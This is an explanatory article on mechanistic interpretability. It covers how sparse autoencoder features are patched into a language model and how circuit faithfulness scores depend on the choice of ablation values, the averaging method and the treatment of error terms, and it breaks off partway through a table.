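# Faithfulness and sparsity when patching sparse autoencoder features into a language model

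## Sparse autoencoder features and how patching tests them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by what happens inside it. For a language model, this means identifying the internal quantities that make the model give one next word a higher probability than another. These quantities often come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few learned "features". To check whether a set of features produces a behaviour, researchers use patching, in which they overwrite features while the model runs and measure how the output changes. The test gives the number of features left intact and the share of the behaviour that survives.

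### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, while Pythia-70M, a very small open model that interpretability researchers often use, has six.

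Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention copies information from one token position to another. The MLP processes the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at a given position is a running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is any of these internal vectors, whether an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream itself.

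After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of being the next token.

After "The teacher", a model with a grasp of English grammar gives "is" a higher logit than "are". After "The teachers" the order is reversed. The logit for the correct verb minus the logit for the wrong one, the logit difference, puts this behaviour into a single number. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, assembled sets of prompt pairs that differ only in the number of the subject, and later work has reused them as a benchmark. The pairs come in four constructions:

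| Construction | Prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

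In the simple construction, the subject is the last token before the verb, so the model can in principle choose the verb from that position alone. When a prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, the verb follows "cars" but has to agree with "secretaries", so attention must bring the subject's number forward.

### Rewriting an activation as a sum of features

Neurons look like the natural units for explaining such a choice, but many of them respond to a jumble of things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. SAEs are an attempt to recover those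 combinations. (The case against neurons is not closed: Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons inside the MLP gave explanations of subject-verb agreement as compact as SAE features did.)

An SAE writes an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction of length one from the SAE's fixed, learned dictionary. Each f is a nonnegative number giving the strength of that direction on the current token. A direction together with its strength is a feature. The vector b is a constant bias, and ε is the error term, the part of the activation that the sum misses. To compute the strengths, the SAE multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and, in the simplest design, sets every negative result to zero. Training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty on the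 total feature strength, and the penalty keeps most strengths at zero. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many.

A toy case with two dimensions and four features makes the arithmetic visible. Let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₄ = (0.8, −0.6), and let the bias be (0.5, 0.5). At the token "teacher" the activation is (2.6, 2.2), and the SAE returns f₁ = 1, f₃ = 2 and zero for the other two. The reconstruction is then

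1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0.5) = (2.7, 2.1)

and the error term is (−0.1, 0.1). With the error term included the equation is exact, so a researcher can substitute the right-hand side for x in the running model and nothing changes. The gain is that each f is now a separate quantity that the researcher can overwrite.

SAE training doesn't use the model's output. As Bricken and colleagues point out, the features could in theory reflect patterns in the text that don't affect what the network does. They therefore tested some features directly. One is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When they set this feature to zero and ran the rest of the model, the predictions for Arabic-script tokens got worse. This is evidence that the feature has a causal role, which the activation statistics alone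 could not have provided.

### Patching "The teacher" with "The teachers"

Activation patching overwrites an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to the technique for non-experts, breaks it down into two prompts and three forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to logits. For the teacher pair, the three passes are as follows.

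The researcher runs the model on "The teachers" and stores the strength of every feature. The researcher then runs it on "The teacher" without intervening and records the logit difference, which is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". In a third pass, also on "The teacher", the researcher replaces one feature's strength at the second token with the stored value from "The teachers", and the later layers compute from the altered vector. The feature's indirect effect is the change in the logit difference between the second and third passes.

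In the toy case, suppose that the later layers compute the logit difference by doubling the second number and subtracting the first. The intact activation (2.6, 2.2) then gives 1.8, in favour of "is". Suppose also that the third feature is active on singular nouns, with strength 2 on "teacher" and 0 on "teachers". Patching it removes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.4, 0.6), which gives a logit difference of −0.2. The indirect effect is therefore −2, and the logit for "are" is now slightly higher than the logit for "is".

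Suppose the fourth feature is active on plural nouns, with strength 0 on "teacher" and 1 on "teachers". Patching it adds (0.8, −0.6) to the activation, and the logit difference again falls from 1.8 to −0.2. Patching the feature has an effect even though it was inactive on the original prompt, because that inactivity was part of the difference between the singular and plural prompts.

Marks and colleagues define the indirect effect with the same pair of prompts, but subtract in the opposite order ("are" minus "is") and use log-probabilities instead of logits. Using log-probabilities doesn't change the result, because a log-probability is a logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token, and that quantity cancels in the subtraction.

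The effects a patch can reveal depend on the pair of prompts. Both teacher prompts are in English, begin with "The", and call for a verb. Features that represent these shared properties have about the same strength in both runs, so patching them has almost no effect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) count this as the main advantage of a well-chosen counterfactual, since it isolates one property and holds the rest fixed. But a feature that the model needs to produce any verb at all will look irrelevant in an experiment that varies only whether the subject is singular or plural.

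Ablation is the broader term for overwriting an activation to remove its information. Besides the value from the counterfactual prompt, researchers use zero or the feature's average over a dataset. The choice matters even in the toy case. If half the prompts are singular and half plural, the singular-noun feature averages 1, and setting it to that average leaves a logit difference of 0.8, compared with −0.2 for the counterfactual value. Zero happens to equal the counterfactual value here, but it is generally an arbitrary choice and can push the activation to values the model never normally produces. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer counterfactual values, partly because they tend to disturb the model less in this way.

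### Features in sets, circuits and complements

Overwriting one feature at a time is a good way to search for candidates, but it can give a badly wrong picture of their combined effect. Suppose two features are active on "teacher" and a later layer raises the logit of "is" when either is present. Ablating one changes nothing because the other is enough, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will discard both. Ablating both removes the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, where the later layer responds only when both features are present, so ablating either one removes the effect even if the other is kept.

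Redundancy of this kind is common in trained models. Some attention heads (the parallel units in an attention block) do little until a researcher ablates another head, and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the ablation's effect, so the ablated head appeared less than a third as important as it was. SAE features also overlap. The Arabic-script feature fails to activate on some instances of the prefix "al-", and a second Arabic feature is active in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues list other features that also help represent Arabic script.

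*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from an image classifier. Suppressing any one of eight selected features throughout the classifier's representation never changed the predicted class. It lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. The classifier may rely on the selected features jointly, or they may matter very little, and ablating them one at a time cannot show which.

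Ablating a set of features is no harder than ablating one. To ablate a set to zero, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the sum of fᵢvᵢ over every feature in the set from the residual stream, then continues the forward pass. It repeats the procedure with an equal number of random features to control for the damage that any subtraction of that size might do.

The test of an explanation usually runs in the opposite direction. The researcher names the features that are supposed to produce the behaviour, leaves them intact, and ablates everything else. The intact set is the circuit and everything outside it is the complement. The members of a circuit are called nodes. A node is normally one feature in one SAE, and error terms can be nodes too if the researcher admits them. For prompts built on a template, Marks and colleagues count the same feature at two token positions as two nodes.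 In free text they pool the positions and count it once, so node counts from the two settings are not comparable. (Their circuits also contain edges, the connections between nodes, but the tests that concern us here keep or ablate nodes.)

If the circuit for the teacher pair is right, the model should still prefer "is" after "The teacher" when only the circuit is intact. Ablating the circuit instead, and leaving its complement intact, should remove the preference. If the preference remains, the complement contains another route to the same answer.

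### Two meanings of sparsity and two of faithfulness

"Sparse" in "sparse autoencoder" refers to the number of features active on a token. The average of this number across tokens is the dictionary sparsity, written L0. In the toy case, two of the four features were active. Circuit size is the number of nodes a researcher keeps to explain one behaviour, whereas L0 is a property of the SAE and is fixed before anyone chooses a behaviour to study.

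A circuit can have far fewer nodes than the prompt has active features. Marks and colleagues report the L0, or average number of active features per token, of each of their 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M. It ranges from 3 on the token embeddings to 215 on one of the attention outputs, and the 19 averages sum to about 1,860 active features per token. For a prompt such as "The girl that the teacher sees", at one token per word, that would be about 11,000 active features. Their circuit for this construction has 86 nodes. A circuit can also include features that are inactive on the prompt. As the plural-noun feature showed, ablation can activate such a feature, and keeping it inactive may be necessary.

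"Faithful" also has two meanings. An SAE is faithful to the activations if its reconstruction lies close to the original vector, while a circuit is faithful to the behaviour if the model still behaves as before when only the circuit is intact. In the toy case, the error term accounts for less than 0.2% of the squared length of the activation, yet using the reconstruction lowers the logit difference by a sixth, from 1.8 to 1.5. A much larger error could do no harm, since shifting the activation by (2, 1) leaves the logit difference at exactly 1.8 because the later layers in the example are not sensitive to that direction.

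Real SAEs show the same mismatch. Marks and colleagues replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction and measured how much of the model's prediction quality on ordinary text the reconstruction recovered, on a scale from 0% (as bad as setting the activation to zero) to 100% (no loss). In Pythia-70M, the SAE for the layer 2 MLP captures 99% of the variance in the activations and recovers 88% of the prediction quality. The SAE for the layer 1 MLP captures only 85% of the variance but recovers 95% of the prediction quality. Prediction quality on ordinary text is also an average over every kind of token, so an SAE could score well on it and still lose the information about grammatical number that the model needs to choose between "is" and "are".

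Work on circuits uses "faithfulness" in the behavioural sense, as the share of the gap between the fully ablated model and the intact model that the circuit recovers. More faithful circuits are usually larger. A person can work out what each of a few dozen features does, but a circuit that small leaves out many features with modest effects, and the behaviour weakens without them. Marks and colleagues kept their circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label every node by hand, and it recovers 21% of the model's performance on the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging size and recovery together. They consider a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components better than one that recovers 90% with 10%. But a larger circuit does not always score higher, because some components push the model towards the wrong answer and adding them lowers the logit difference.

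## Computing the faithfulness score from logit differences

The faithfulness score measures how much of a behaviour, such as subject-verb agreement, a circuit preserves. Researchers calculate it from the logit difference in three versions of the model: the intact model, the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the model with every node ablated. The score depends heavily on what they measure, how they average over prompts, and which values they write into the ablated nodes.

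### Why the logit difference

The probability of the correct verb looks like a more natural measure, but it gives the same contribution very different weights in different contexts. If "is" and "are" were the only candidates, a logit difference of d would give "is" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit difference. When the rest of the model supplies −1, the feature raises the probability of "is" from 27% to 73%. When the rest supplies 4, the same feature raises it from 98.2% to 99.8%. The logit difference goes up by 2 in both cases. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it the more natural unit for this reason. The logits are close to a linear function of the final sum in the residual stream, so equal contributions to that sum produce roughly equal changes. (The model rescales the sum before computing the logits, so the relation is only approximate.)

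Accuracy is an even coarser measure. A circuit that cuts the logit difference from 3.2 to 0.1 loses no accuracy, while a drop from 0.1 to −0.1 turns a right answer into a wrong one. When many features each contribute a little, an accuracy score attributes the whole effect to whichever one happens to make the answer correct.

The subtraction also removes influences that the two verbs share, so the difference reflects the choice between singular and plural. For example, a feature that signals an upcoming verb raises the logits of "is" and "are" together, and its effect cancels.

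Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the measures on several tasks and recommended the logit difference. One of the tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work on this model had found two attention heads that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on a prompt with a name swapped and restored heads one at a time to their values from the original prompt. They detected both heads with the logit difference but only one with probability.

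The logit difference covers only two tokens, though, so a circuit can preserve it while greatly changing the other probabilities. Suppose the intact model gives "is" 60%, "are" 10% and all other tokens together 30%. With only the circuit intact, it gives them 6%, 1% and 93%. The ratio of "is" to "are" is six to one in both cases, so the logit difference stays at about 1.8 and the circuit appears perfectly faithful, although the combined probability of the two verbs has fallen from 70% to 7%.

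The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence detects this kind of damage. It compares two whole probability distributions by summing p × log(p/q) over the tokens, where p is the intact model's probability and q is the circuit's. It is zero only when the two distributions match. In the example, it is 1.27 if we treat "all other tokens" as a single token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses KL divergence at the last position to measure faithfulness, and adds the circuit's accuracy and the average probability of the correct token. But KL divergence also penalises changes unrelated to grammar, such as a shift of probability from "of" to "in".

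Heimersheim and Nanda point out another weakness. The logit difference can rise either because the correct verb's logit increases or because the wrong verb's logit decreases. If the model starts out strongly preferring the wrong verb, almost any damage that flattens its output will raise the difference towards zero and look like a partial recovery. They advise checking the two logits separately. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that no measure is perfect, but use the logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, on the basis of Zhang and Nanda's evidence.

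### The formula

Let m be the logit difference averaged over a set of prompts. For "The teacher" that means "is" minus "are", and for "The teachers" it means "are" minus "is". Write m(M) for the intact model, m(C) for the model with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) for the model with every node ablated, which amounts to an empty circuit. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

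The denominator is the whole gap between the fully ablated and the intact model, and the numerator is the part of the gap that the circuit recovers. Completeness uses the same ratio with the complement in place of the circuit:

completeness = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M \ C stands for everything outside C. The ideal values are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a *low* completeness score is the good result, in spite of the name.

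Suppose the intact model has an average logit difference of 3.2, the fully ablated model 0.2, the circuit 2.0 and the complement 0.5. Then

faithfulness = (2.0 − 0.2) / (3.2 − 0.2) = 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.60

completeness = (0.5 − 0.2) / (3.2 − 0.2) = 0.3 / 3.0 = 0.10

The two scores add up to 0.70, but they don't have to add up to 1. In this example, 30% of the gap appears only when the circuit and its complement are both intact, as with an AND gate that takes one input from each. With an OR gate, both scores would be close to 1.

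The baseline of 0.2 can arise from an unbalanced set of prompts. If researchers ablate every node with fixed values, the model has no information about the prompt and produces the same logits every time. Suppose these logits favour "is" by 1. The model then scores +1 on singular prompts and −1 on plural ones, so a set with 60% singular prompts averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Marks and colleagues interpret this baseline, m(∅), as the model's "prior" performance, which it reaches with information about the task but not about the particular input. Subtracting it prevents the imbalance in the prompts from inflating a circuit's score.

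Some work leaves out the baseline and reports m(C) / m(M). In the example this gives 0.63, close to the 0.60 obtained with the baseline. But if the fully ablated model scored 1.7, a circuit scoring 2.0 would still get 0.63 without the baseline and only 0.20 with it. Another option is to report the difference m(M) − m(C), here 1.2 logits. Mueller and colleagues prefer the normalised ratio because 0 and 1 then have fixed meanings.

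The faithfulness score should be calculated on different prompts from those used to find the circuit. Arora and colleagues choose their circuits on 300 pairs for each grammatical construction and score them on 40 others. New prompts contain new nouns, which is a problem in the earliest layers, where many features respond to particular words. A circuit chosen on prompts about teachers may lack the features for "secretaries" even if it handles grammatical number correctly. Marks and colleagues therefore evaluate only the last two thirds of the circuit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which uses the same type of circuit, keeps all embedding and layer 0 features in Pythia-70M, whether or not they were selected. In both cases the score measures how the circuit uses words that the model has already recognised.

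### Averaging before or after dividing

The formula averages the logit differences first and divides once at the end. A researcher could also compute a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. The results can be far apart, as two prompts are enough to show:

| | Intact | Fully ablated | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
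| Average | 2.25 | 0 | 1.3 | |

Dividing the averages gives 1.3 / 2.25 = 0.58. Averaging the ratios gives (0.50 + 1.20) / 2 = 0.85.

The ratio of averages is a weighted mean of the individual ratios, with each prompt weighted by the gap between the intact and the fully ablated model. Prompt A's gap is eight times prompt B's, so it gets eight times the weight. This weighting is usually sensible, because a ratio from a prompt where the model barely has a preference is weak evidence about the mechanism. Marks et al. and Arora et al. both average before dividing.

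However, averaging first can hide large errors that cancel. A circuit that recovers half the gap on one prompt and one and a half times the gap on another, equally weighted prompt scores a perfect 1.0, although it matches the model on neither. Readers need the spread across prompts as well as the average to notice this.

### Four values for an ablated feature

The ablation value affects both m(C) and m(∅), so its effect on the score is hard to guess. We can follow each step in the toy model of "The teacher", where the third feature is active on singular nouns and the fourth on plural nouns. Suppose the first feature has strength 1 on both "teacher" and "teachers", the second is never active, and no feature is active on "The". One unit of the first feature changes the logit difference by −1, one unit of the third by +1 and one unit of the fourth by −2. The bias and the error term stay in place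 and together contribute 0.8. On "The teacher", the intact model's logit difference is 0.8 − 1 + 2 = 1.8.

Let the circuit contain only the singular-noun feature. Four common choices of ablation value give these results on "The teacher":

| Value for ablated features | Plural-noun feature | m(∅) | m(C) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
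| Mean at the same position | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Value on "The teachers" | 1 | −2.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

The circuit, the model and the prompt are identical in every row. Zero ablation removes the first feature, which was holding the logit difference down, so the circuit overshoots the intact model. Counterfactual ablation leaves the first feature as it was but switches the plural-noun feature on at full strength. The circuit now slightly prefers the wrong verb, yet it still scores 0.5, because its baseline is the model's answer to "The teachers" and it has come halfway back from there. A score of 0.5 under mean ablation and a score of 0.5 under counterfactual ablation can therefore describe quite different behaviour. (The two scores agree exactly here because the later layers of the toy model only add and subtract, and the mean lies halfway between the two prompts. Real layers give no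 such guarantee.)

Averaging over all tokens is a poor choice when prompts follow a template. The singular-noun feature averages 1 on the second token, but including "The", where it is always inactive, brings the mean down to 0.5. The ablation would then set the feature to 0.5 even on "The". Marks and colleagues avoid this by taking a separate mean for each position. This requires prompts in which each position always has the same role, which is usually not the case in free text.

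Most features in a real dictionary are off on nearly every prompt. If a feature has strength 5 on one prompt in fifty and is off on the current one, zero ablation leaves it at 0, mean ablation raises it to 0.1, and counterfactual ablation leaves it at 0 unless the feature is active on the paired prompt, in which case it rises to 5. A shift of 0.1 is negligible for one feature, but mean ablation shifts every rarely active feature in the complement, so thousands of features that should be off become weakly active at once. When mean ablation covers the whole dictionary, these small strengths add up to the average reconstruction, which at least lies in the middle of the model's usual activations. Zero ablation would leave only the SAE's bias vector, which may not resemble any activation the model produces.

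The choice of ablation matters more for a feature that is active on every prompt, such as one that signals that a verb is due. Mean ablation, like counterfactual patching, doesn't reveal the feature's importance, so a circuit can omit it without a lower faithfulness score. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include it. The same prompts therefore yield different circuits, and neither is wrong. The zero-ablation circuit covers both predicting a verb and making it agree with the subject, while the mean-ablation circuit covers only the agreement.

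A circuit has to include the least when its complement is set to counterfactual values, because the complement then keeps everything that the two prompts share. The paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which studies language models trained to have mostly zero weights, reports that in early experiments activation patching made good scores much easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits. The paper uses mean ablation instead and says that this gave much more complete circuits. It also acknowledges existing objections that mean values can push the model into states outside its normal range, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model needs.

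### How far the choices move a score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured these effects on circuits that other researchers had published. Their main case is the IOI circuit for GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues assembled by hand from attention heads and which originally scored 87%, calculated as m(C) / m(M) without a baseline. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with means over prompts containing three unrelated names. They also specified, as part of the circuit, the token positions at which each head mattered.

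Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in several ways. When they ablated edges, the connections through which one component receives another's output, instead of whole heads, the scores rose substantially. The median for the edge test with specified positions went well above 100%, which is awkward because this test matches the original hypothesis most closely. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position, and also when they used activations from a single prompt with unrelated names instead of mean activations, although the second drop was not statistically significant for edges. Depending on the combination of these choices, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%.

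Even small details affected the score. The circuit consistently scored better when the prompt named the recipient second rather than first. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the means. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts gave substantially higher results than dividing the averages. Within a single method, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few extreme prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed had used the same combination of settings.

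Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers compiled from a known program, for which the correct circuit should be indisputable. One of these models computes the proportion of preceding characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its values with those from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes the positions and makes it look essential. An earlier comparison had used the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth and scored three search algorithms lower for failing to recover it fully, although all three used or approximated values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues also used values from other inputs to define the true circuit, and adapted two of the algorithms to score edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

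These experiments used attention heads and MLP blocks, so the size of the shifts may not carry over to SAE features. The underlying argument still applies because it concerns what an ablation removes, regardless of the type of node. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a task requires specifying the ablation as well as the set of prompts.

Later work has mostly responded by standardizing the procedure. Mueller and colleagues assign a counterfactual to each prompt in their benchmark and use it for every evaluation. They also compared circuits found with different ablation values. With the same search method on IOI in GPT-2 small, faithfulness differed from 1 by an average of 0.03 across circuit sizes for circuits found with counterfactual values, and by 0.29 for those found with mean values. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the evaluation also used counterfactual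 values, so it is not evidence that the other circuits were wrong. The result still matters for SAE circuits, because Marks and colleagues choose features by their counterfactual effects and then score the circuit with means.

This sensitivity persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains language models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, and tests the resulting circuits with counterfactual values. With mean ablation instead, accuracy on a task about completing Python documentation fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of ablated connections, which would make small circuits the most sensitive.

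Comparisons between circuits seem to depend less on the ablation method than the scores do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across six tasks and five models using zero ablation, and their conclusions still held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. But studies still don't share a standard method. Among those from 2026, Li and Subramani use zeros, Arora and colleagues use means and *Circuit Condensation* uses counterfactual values, so readers cannot compare their scores directly.

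### Choosing the least harmful value

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which overwriting an activation can lower performance. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state it never encountered in training. Only the drop caused by deletion measures how important the original activation was. The plural-noun feature that switches on during counterfactual ablation is an example of spoofing.

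Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces each ablated component with the constant that does the least damage. An optimiser starts from the mean and adjusts the constant to minimise the KL divergence between the ablated and intact models' outputs over the whole set of prompts. Since the constant is the same for every prompt, it cannot carry information about any particular one.

No other uninformative value can do better. Any method that ignores the prompt either uses a fixed constant or draws a value at random. A random draw gives an average of the losses from the different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. This applies to zeros, means and activations from randomly chosen prompts. It doesn't apply to counterfactual values, because a paired prompt shares most of its words with the original and so carries some information about it.

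For the median attention head or MLP block on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from spoofing. For circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave 62% less loss than mean ablation and 32% less than counterfactual ablation. The handmade IOI circuit also compared better with other circuits under optimal ablation. Under the other methods, an algorithm could find circuits with fewer edges and at least 84% less loss than the handmade one, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss.

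The method has two drawbacks for scoring circuits. First, because the constants are chosen to help the circuit, they can supply anything that all the prompts have in common. A high score therefore shows what the circuit can achieve with well-chosen constants at the nodes outside it, though those nodes may never take such values in the intact model. Second, the method requires a lot of computation, because the best constants depend on which nodes the circuit contains and have to be found again for each candidate. Mueller and colleagues found the full procedure impractical for larger models and instead learned one set of constants in advance. Circuits found with these constants did about as well as those found with means.

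### Scores above 1, below 0 and on single prompts

Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A score above 1 means the circuit favours the correct verb more strongly than the intact model does. This usually happens when the complement contains features that oppose the correct answer, as the first feature does in the zero-ablation row of the toy table. A negative score means the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model, for instance because it contains the opposing features but not the ones that normally outweigh them.

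Real SAE circuits produce such scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* examines garden-path sentences, whose early words suggest a reading that later words rule out. Its circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48 on one type of sentence, and its circuits in the larger Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23 on two types. As the researchers included more features, the scores generally moved toward 1, but slowly, and they sometimes moved away from it.

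If the aim is to explain what the model does, a circuit that scores 3.48 is wrong by 2.48 times the gap, a larger error than an empty circuit's. If the aim is to find the features that support the correct answer, overshooting may be acceptable. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for both aims, and they report separate measures for the two. Heimersheim and Nanda call the effect of opposing components an unsolved problem for judging circuits, since a circuit with only half of the supporting components and none of the opposing ones can look like a full recovery.

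A small denominator can also produce extreme scores. If the intact model's logit difference is only 0.1 above the baseline, an error of 0.2 in the circuit's logit difference moves the score by 2. Averaging over many prompts before dividing usually prevents this, but that isn't possible when explaining the model's answer to a single prompt.

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran into this problem when they looked for circuits that explain single answers to multiple-choice exam questions. Their measure was the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, and their baseline was the model's result on a corrupted version of the question. Three examples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct show what can go wrong:

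| | Intact | Corrupted question | Circuit | Usual score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1 the gap is only 0.12, so a modest error produces a huge score. On question 2 the model does better on the corrupted question than on the original, which makes the denominator negative. The circuit scores above 1 even though it does worse than the intact model does on either version of the question. On question 3 the circuit no longer gives the correct answer, and the score falls far below zero.

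The clipped score, which Wu and Barez call normalised deviation faithfulness, measures how far the circuit is from the intact model in either direction:

clipped score = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1)

with the corrupted question supplying m(∅). If f is the usual score, this equals 1 − |1 − f|, with negative results set to 0. A circuit at 0.8 and a circuit at 1.2 both get 0.8, and anything below 0 or above 2 gets 0. No single prompt can then dominate an average. For prompts A and B above, the clipped scores are 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.65.

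Clipping limits the effect of a small denominator on the score but doesn't make the comparison more informative. The circuit for question 1 differs from the intact model by 0.14 and scores 0, while the circuit for question 2 differs by 0.08 and scores 0.68, mainly because the gap in the denominator is almost twice as wide. Clipping also gives the same score of 0 to question 1, where the circuit slightly overshoots the intact model, and question 3, where it fails to reproduce the intact model's confident correct answer.

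## Putting the autoencoder into the forward pass and accounting for its error

Researchers insert the SAE at one or more points in a language model's forward pass so that they can keep some features and overwrite others. The SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, so they must also decide what to do with the error term. They can leave it unchanged, overwrite it, omit it or treat it as a possible member of the circuit. This choice determines whether the faithfulness score applies to the original model or only to the part that the SAE captures.

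### Inserting the SAE

Suppose the SAE is attached to the residual stream after layer 3. At each token position, the SAE encodes the activation x as feature strengths and decodes them into a reconstruction x̂. The researcher stores the error term, ε = x − x̂, overwrites the strengths of the chosen features, so that each fᵢ becomes fᵢ′, decodes again and adds the stored error back:

x′ = f₁′v₁ + f₂′v₂ + f₃′v₃ + … + b + ε

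The next layer receives x′ instead of x, and the forward pass continues to the logits.

If the researcher changes none of the strengths, x′ equals x and the model's output stays the same, apart from rounding. Confirming this is a useful check on the code, but not evidence that the SAE is good. An untrained SAE with random directions would also pass, because its larger error term would contain everything its reconstruction missed.

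Subtracting the original equation from the altered one gives a simpler way to see the edit:

x′ = x + (f₁′ − f₁)v₁ + (f₂′ − f₂)v₂ + (f₃′ − f₃)v₃ + …

The bias and the error cancel, so as long as the error is added back, altering features changes the activation only by adding or removing multiples of their directions.

In the toy model of "The teacher", setting the singular-noun feature to 0 gave the activation (1.4, 0.6) and a logit difference of −0.2, compared with 1.8 for the intact model. That calculation included the error term (−0.1, 0.1). Without it, the same edit gives (1.5, 0.5) and a logit difference of −0.5. A researcher who compared this result with the intact model would report an effect of −2.3 instead of −2. The extra −0.3 comes from the SAE's inaccuracy, not from the feature.

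With SAEs in several places, the researcher must also decide how to handle the errors of the later SAEs. Marks and colleagues use a separate SAE for each attention output, each MLP output and the residual stream at each layer. Overwriting a feature in an early layer changes the activations that reach the later SAEs, so their features and error terms change as well. The researcher can either use each later error as computed in the altered run or replace it with the "clean" value stored from an intact run.

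Reusing the SAE error from the clean run can bring back information that the ablation was supposed to remove. Suppose a signal in layer 2 depends entirely on a layer 1 feature and adds 2 to the logit difference. The layer 2 SAE captures 1.5 of this in a feature and leaves 0.5 in its error. Ablating the layer 1 feature removes the signal from layer 2, so a recomputed error contains none of it. Inserting the clean error instead adds 0.5 back to the logit difference.

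### Four treatments of the error

The intact model in the earlier faithfulness example had an average logit difference of 3.2, and the fully ablated model 0.2. Suppose a researcher selects one set of features and tests it with four different treatments of the error terms. The other numbers here are also invented:

| Error terms | Reference model | All features ablated | Selected features intact | Score |
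|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at clean values | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.61 |
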